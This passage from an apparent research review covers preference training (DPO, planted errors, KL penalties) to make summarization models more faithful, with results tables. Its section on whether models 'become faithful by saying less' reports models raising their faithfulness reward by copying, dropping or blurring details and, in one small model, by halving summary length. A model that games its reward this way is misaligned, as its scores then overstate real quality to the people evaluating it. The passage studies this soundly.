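Liu and colleagues used the corrections to train models that edit summaries. On summaries people had marked as wrong, an 11-billion-parameter model raised the DAE score from 0.70 to 0.84 without feedback on the summary it was editing. With the human instruction, it reached 0.90, the same as the human edits. The written feedback therefore helped, but someone had to find each error first. Even without feedback, the model had the advantage of editing only summaries known to contain an error.

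An original summary and its corrected version would also make a good preference pair, since they differ in little except the error. At $1.20 to $2.00 per assignment, 10,000 assignments would cost $12,000 to $20,000. But the pairs would still contain any errors the annotators missed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that DeFacto's annotators missed many, and an error left in both versions cancels out in DPO. The annotators also agreed much more on whether a summary had an extrinsic error (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56) than on whether it had an intrinsic one (0.19).

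Developers can avoid the search by adding an error to a presumably faithful summary and using the damaged version as the rejected summary. *TrueBrief*, a project at JPMorgan Chase, had a language model replace names and other specific details with false ones, then rewrite one or more sentences to include unsupported information. It tested the pairs on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using an automatic faithfulness score with a maximum of 1.

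| Parameters | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO outperformed supervised fine-tuning only for the two smallest models. The larger models already scored close to the maximum, so the score may not have captured further improvement. Planted errors may also be too crude for the larger models, since a model that rarely confuses two names has little to learn from a summary with the names swapped.

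The kind of damage also mattered. For the smallest model, DPO reached 0.77 when the rejected summaries combined false details with one rewritten sentence. When at least half of the summary was rewritten, the score was 0.71, slightly below the untrained model's. With so much rewritten, the model could tell the summaries apart by style, so it could rely less on the facts. Giving it several damaged versions of each summary didn't help either. These results are consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that BART learned most from pairs that differed very little.

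### Do the models become faithful by saying less?

Every method so far could improve faithfulness in an unhelpful way, by making models copy more or include less. The summary "Council closing Mill Lane pool in March" is faithful, but it leaves out the reason for the closure and the petition against it.

Choi and colleagues repeated MPO for three rounds, each time using the latest model's beam-search summaries as the preferred ones. AlignScore improved, but the model copied more and more from the posts, and one third-round summary was close to the post's title. Beam search already slightly favours copying, and each round of training strengthened that tendency.

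Roit and colleagues' summaries shrank from an average of 21.7 tokens to 17.7 with the weaker KL penalty. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training with the stronger penalty, usually from unfaithful to faithful. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people had been arrested. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something vaguer, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut much more and got its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

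For the largest model, though, length explains only part of the improvement. If every token were equally likely to introduce an error, and 27.3% of summaries with 21.7 tokens are free of errors, then about 35% of summaries with 17.7 tokens should be. The raters judged 56.6% to be free of errors. The calculation is rough, since a model that drops the details most likely to be wrong will gain more than one that cuts at random. But the raters also found the shorter summaries more salient, so the model probably didn't drop important content. It also didn't copy long passages. Its summaries used more words from the article (75% against 69%), but the average copied stretch was still about one word long.

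Dropping details is also often the right correction. Raters considered only 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries attributable to the articles, so a supervised model trained on them learns to add unsupported details. Liu and colleagues' annotators tried to change as little as possible, but they also made summaries shorter and closer to the article's wording, mostly by removing text. Making XSum summaries more faithful therefore involves losing some detail and originality.

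Song and colleagues provide the clearest test because they also trained models on one quality at a time and used automatic scores to measure the effect on the others.

| Trained to improve | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness only | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness only | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness only | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
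| All three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training on faithfulness alone hardly changed how many key facts the summaries covered, but a much larger share of their sentences conveyed one, so the model seems to have dropped mostly secondary material. Training on completeness alone made the summaries less faithful, much as the preference for detail did in the earlier worked example. With all three qualities in the labels, the model gave up about one point of faithfulness and covered more key facts than before training.

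That model didn't become faithful by copying either. Its abstractiveness score, which measures how much of the wording is new, stayed at about 0.69, while supervised fine-tuning on the best available summaries lowered it to 0.59. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods train the model. Supervised fine-tuning gives it a single summary of each document to imitate, whereas DPO can give it several acceptable ones.

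Copying or shorter length could still explain some methods' gains. Ye and colleagues report neither the length of their summaries nor how much the summaries copy, although they acknowledge that their models leave out details to reduce the risk of errors. Much of BART's large gain on XSum could therefore come from copying, which would raise AlignScore and FactCC without making the model better at paraphrasing. A comparison with summaries from models without this training, matched for length and amount of copying, would show how much of the gain remains.
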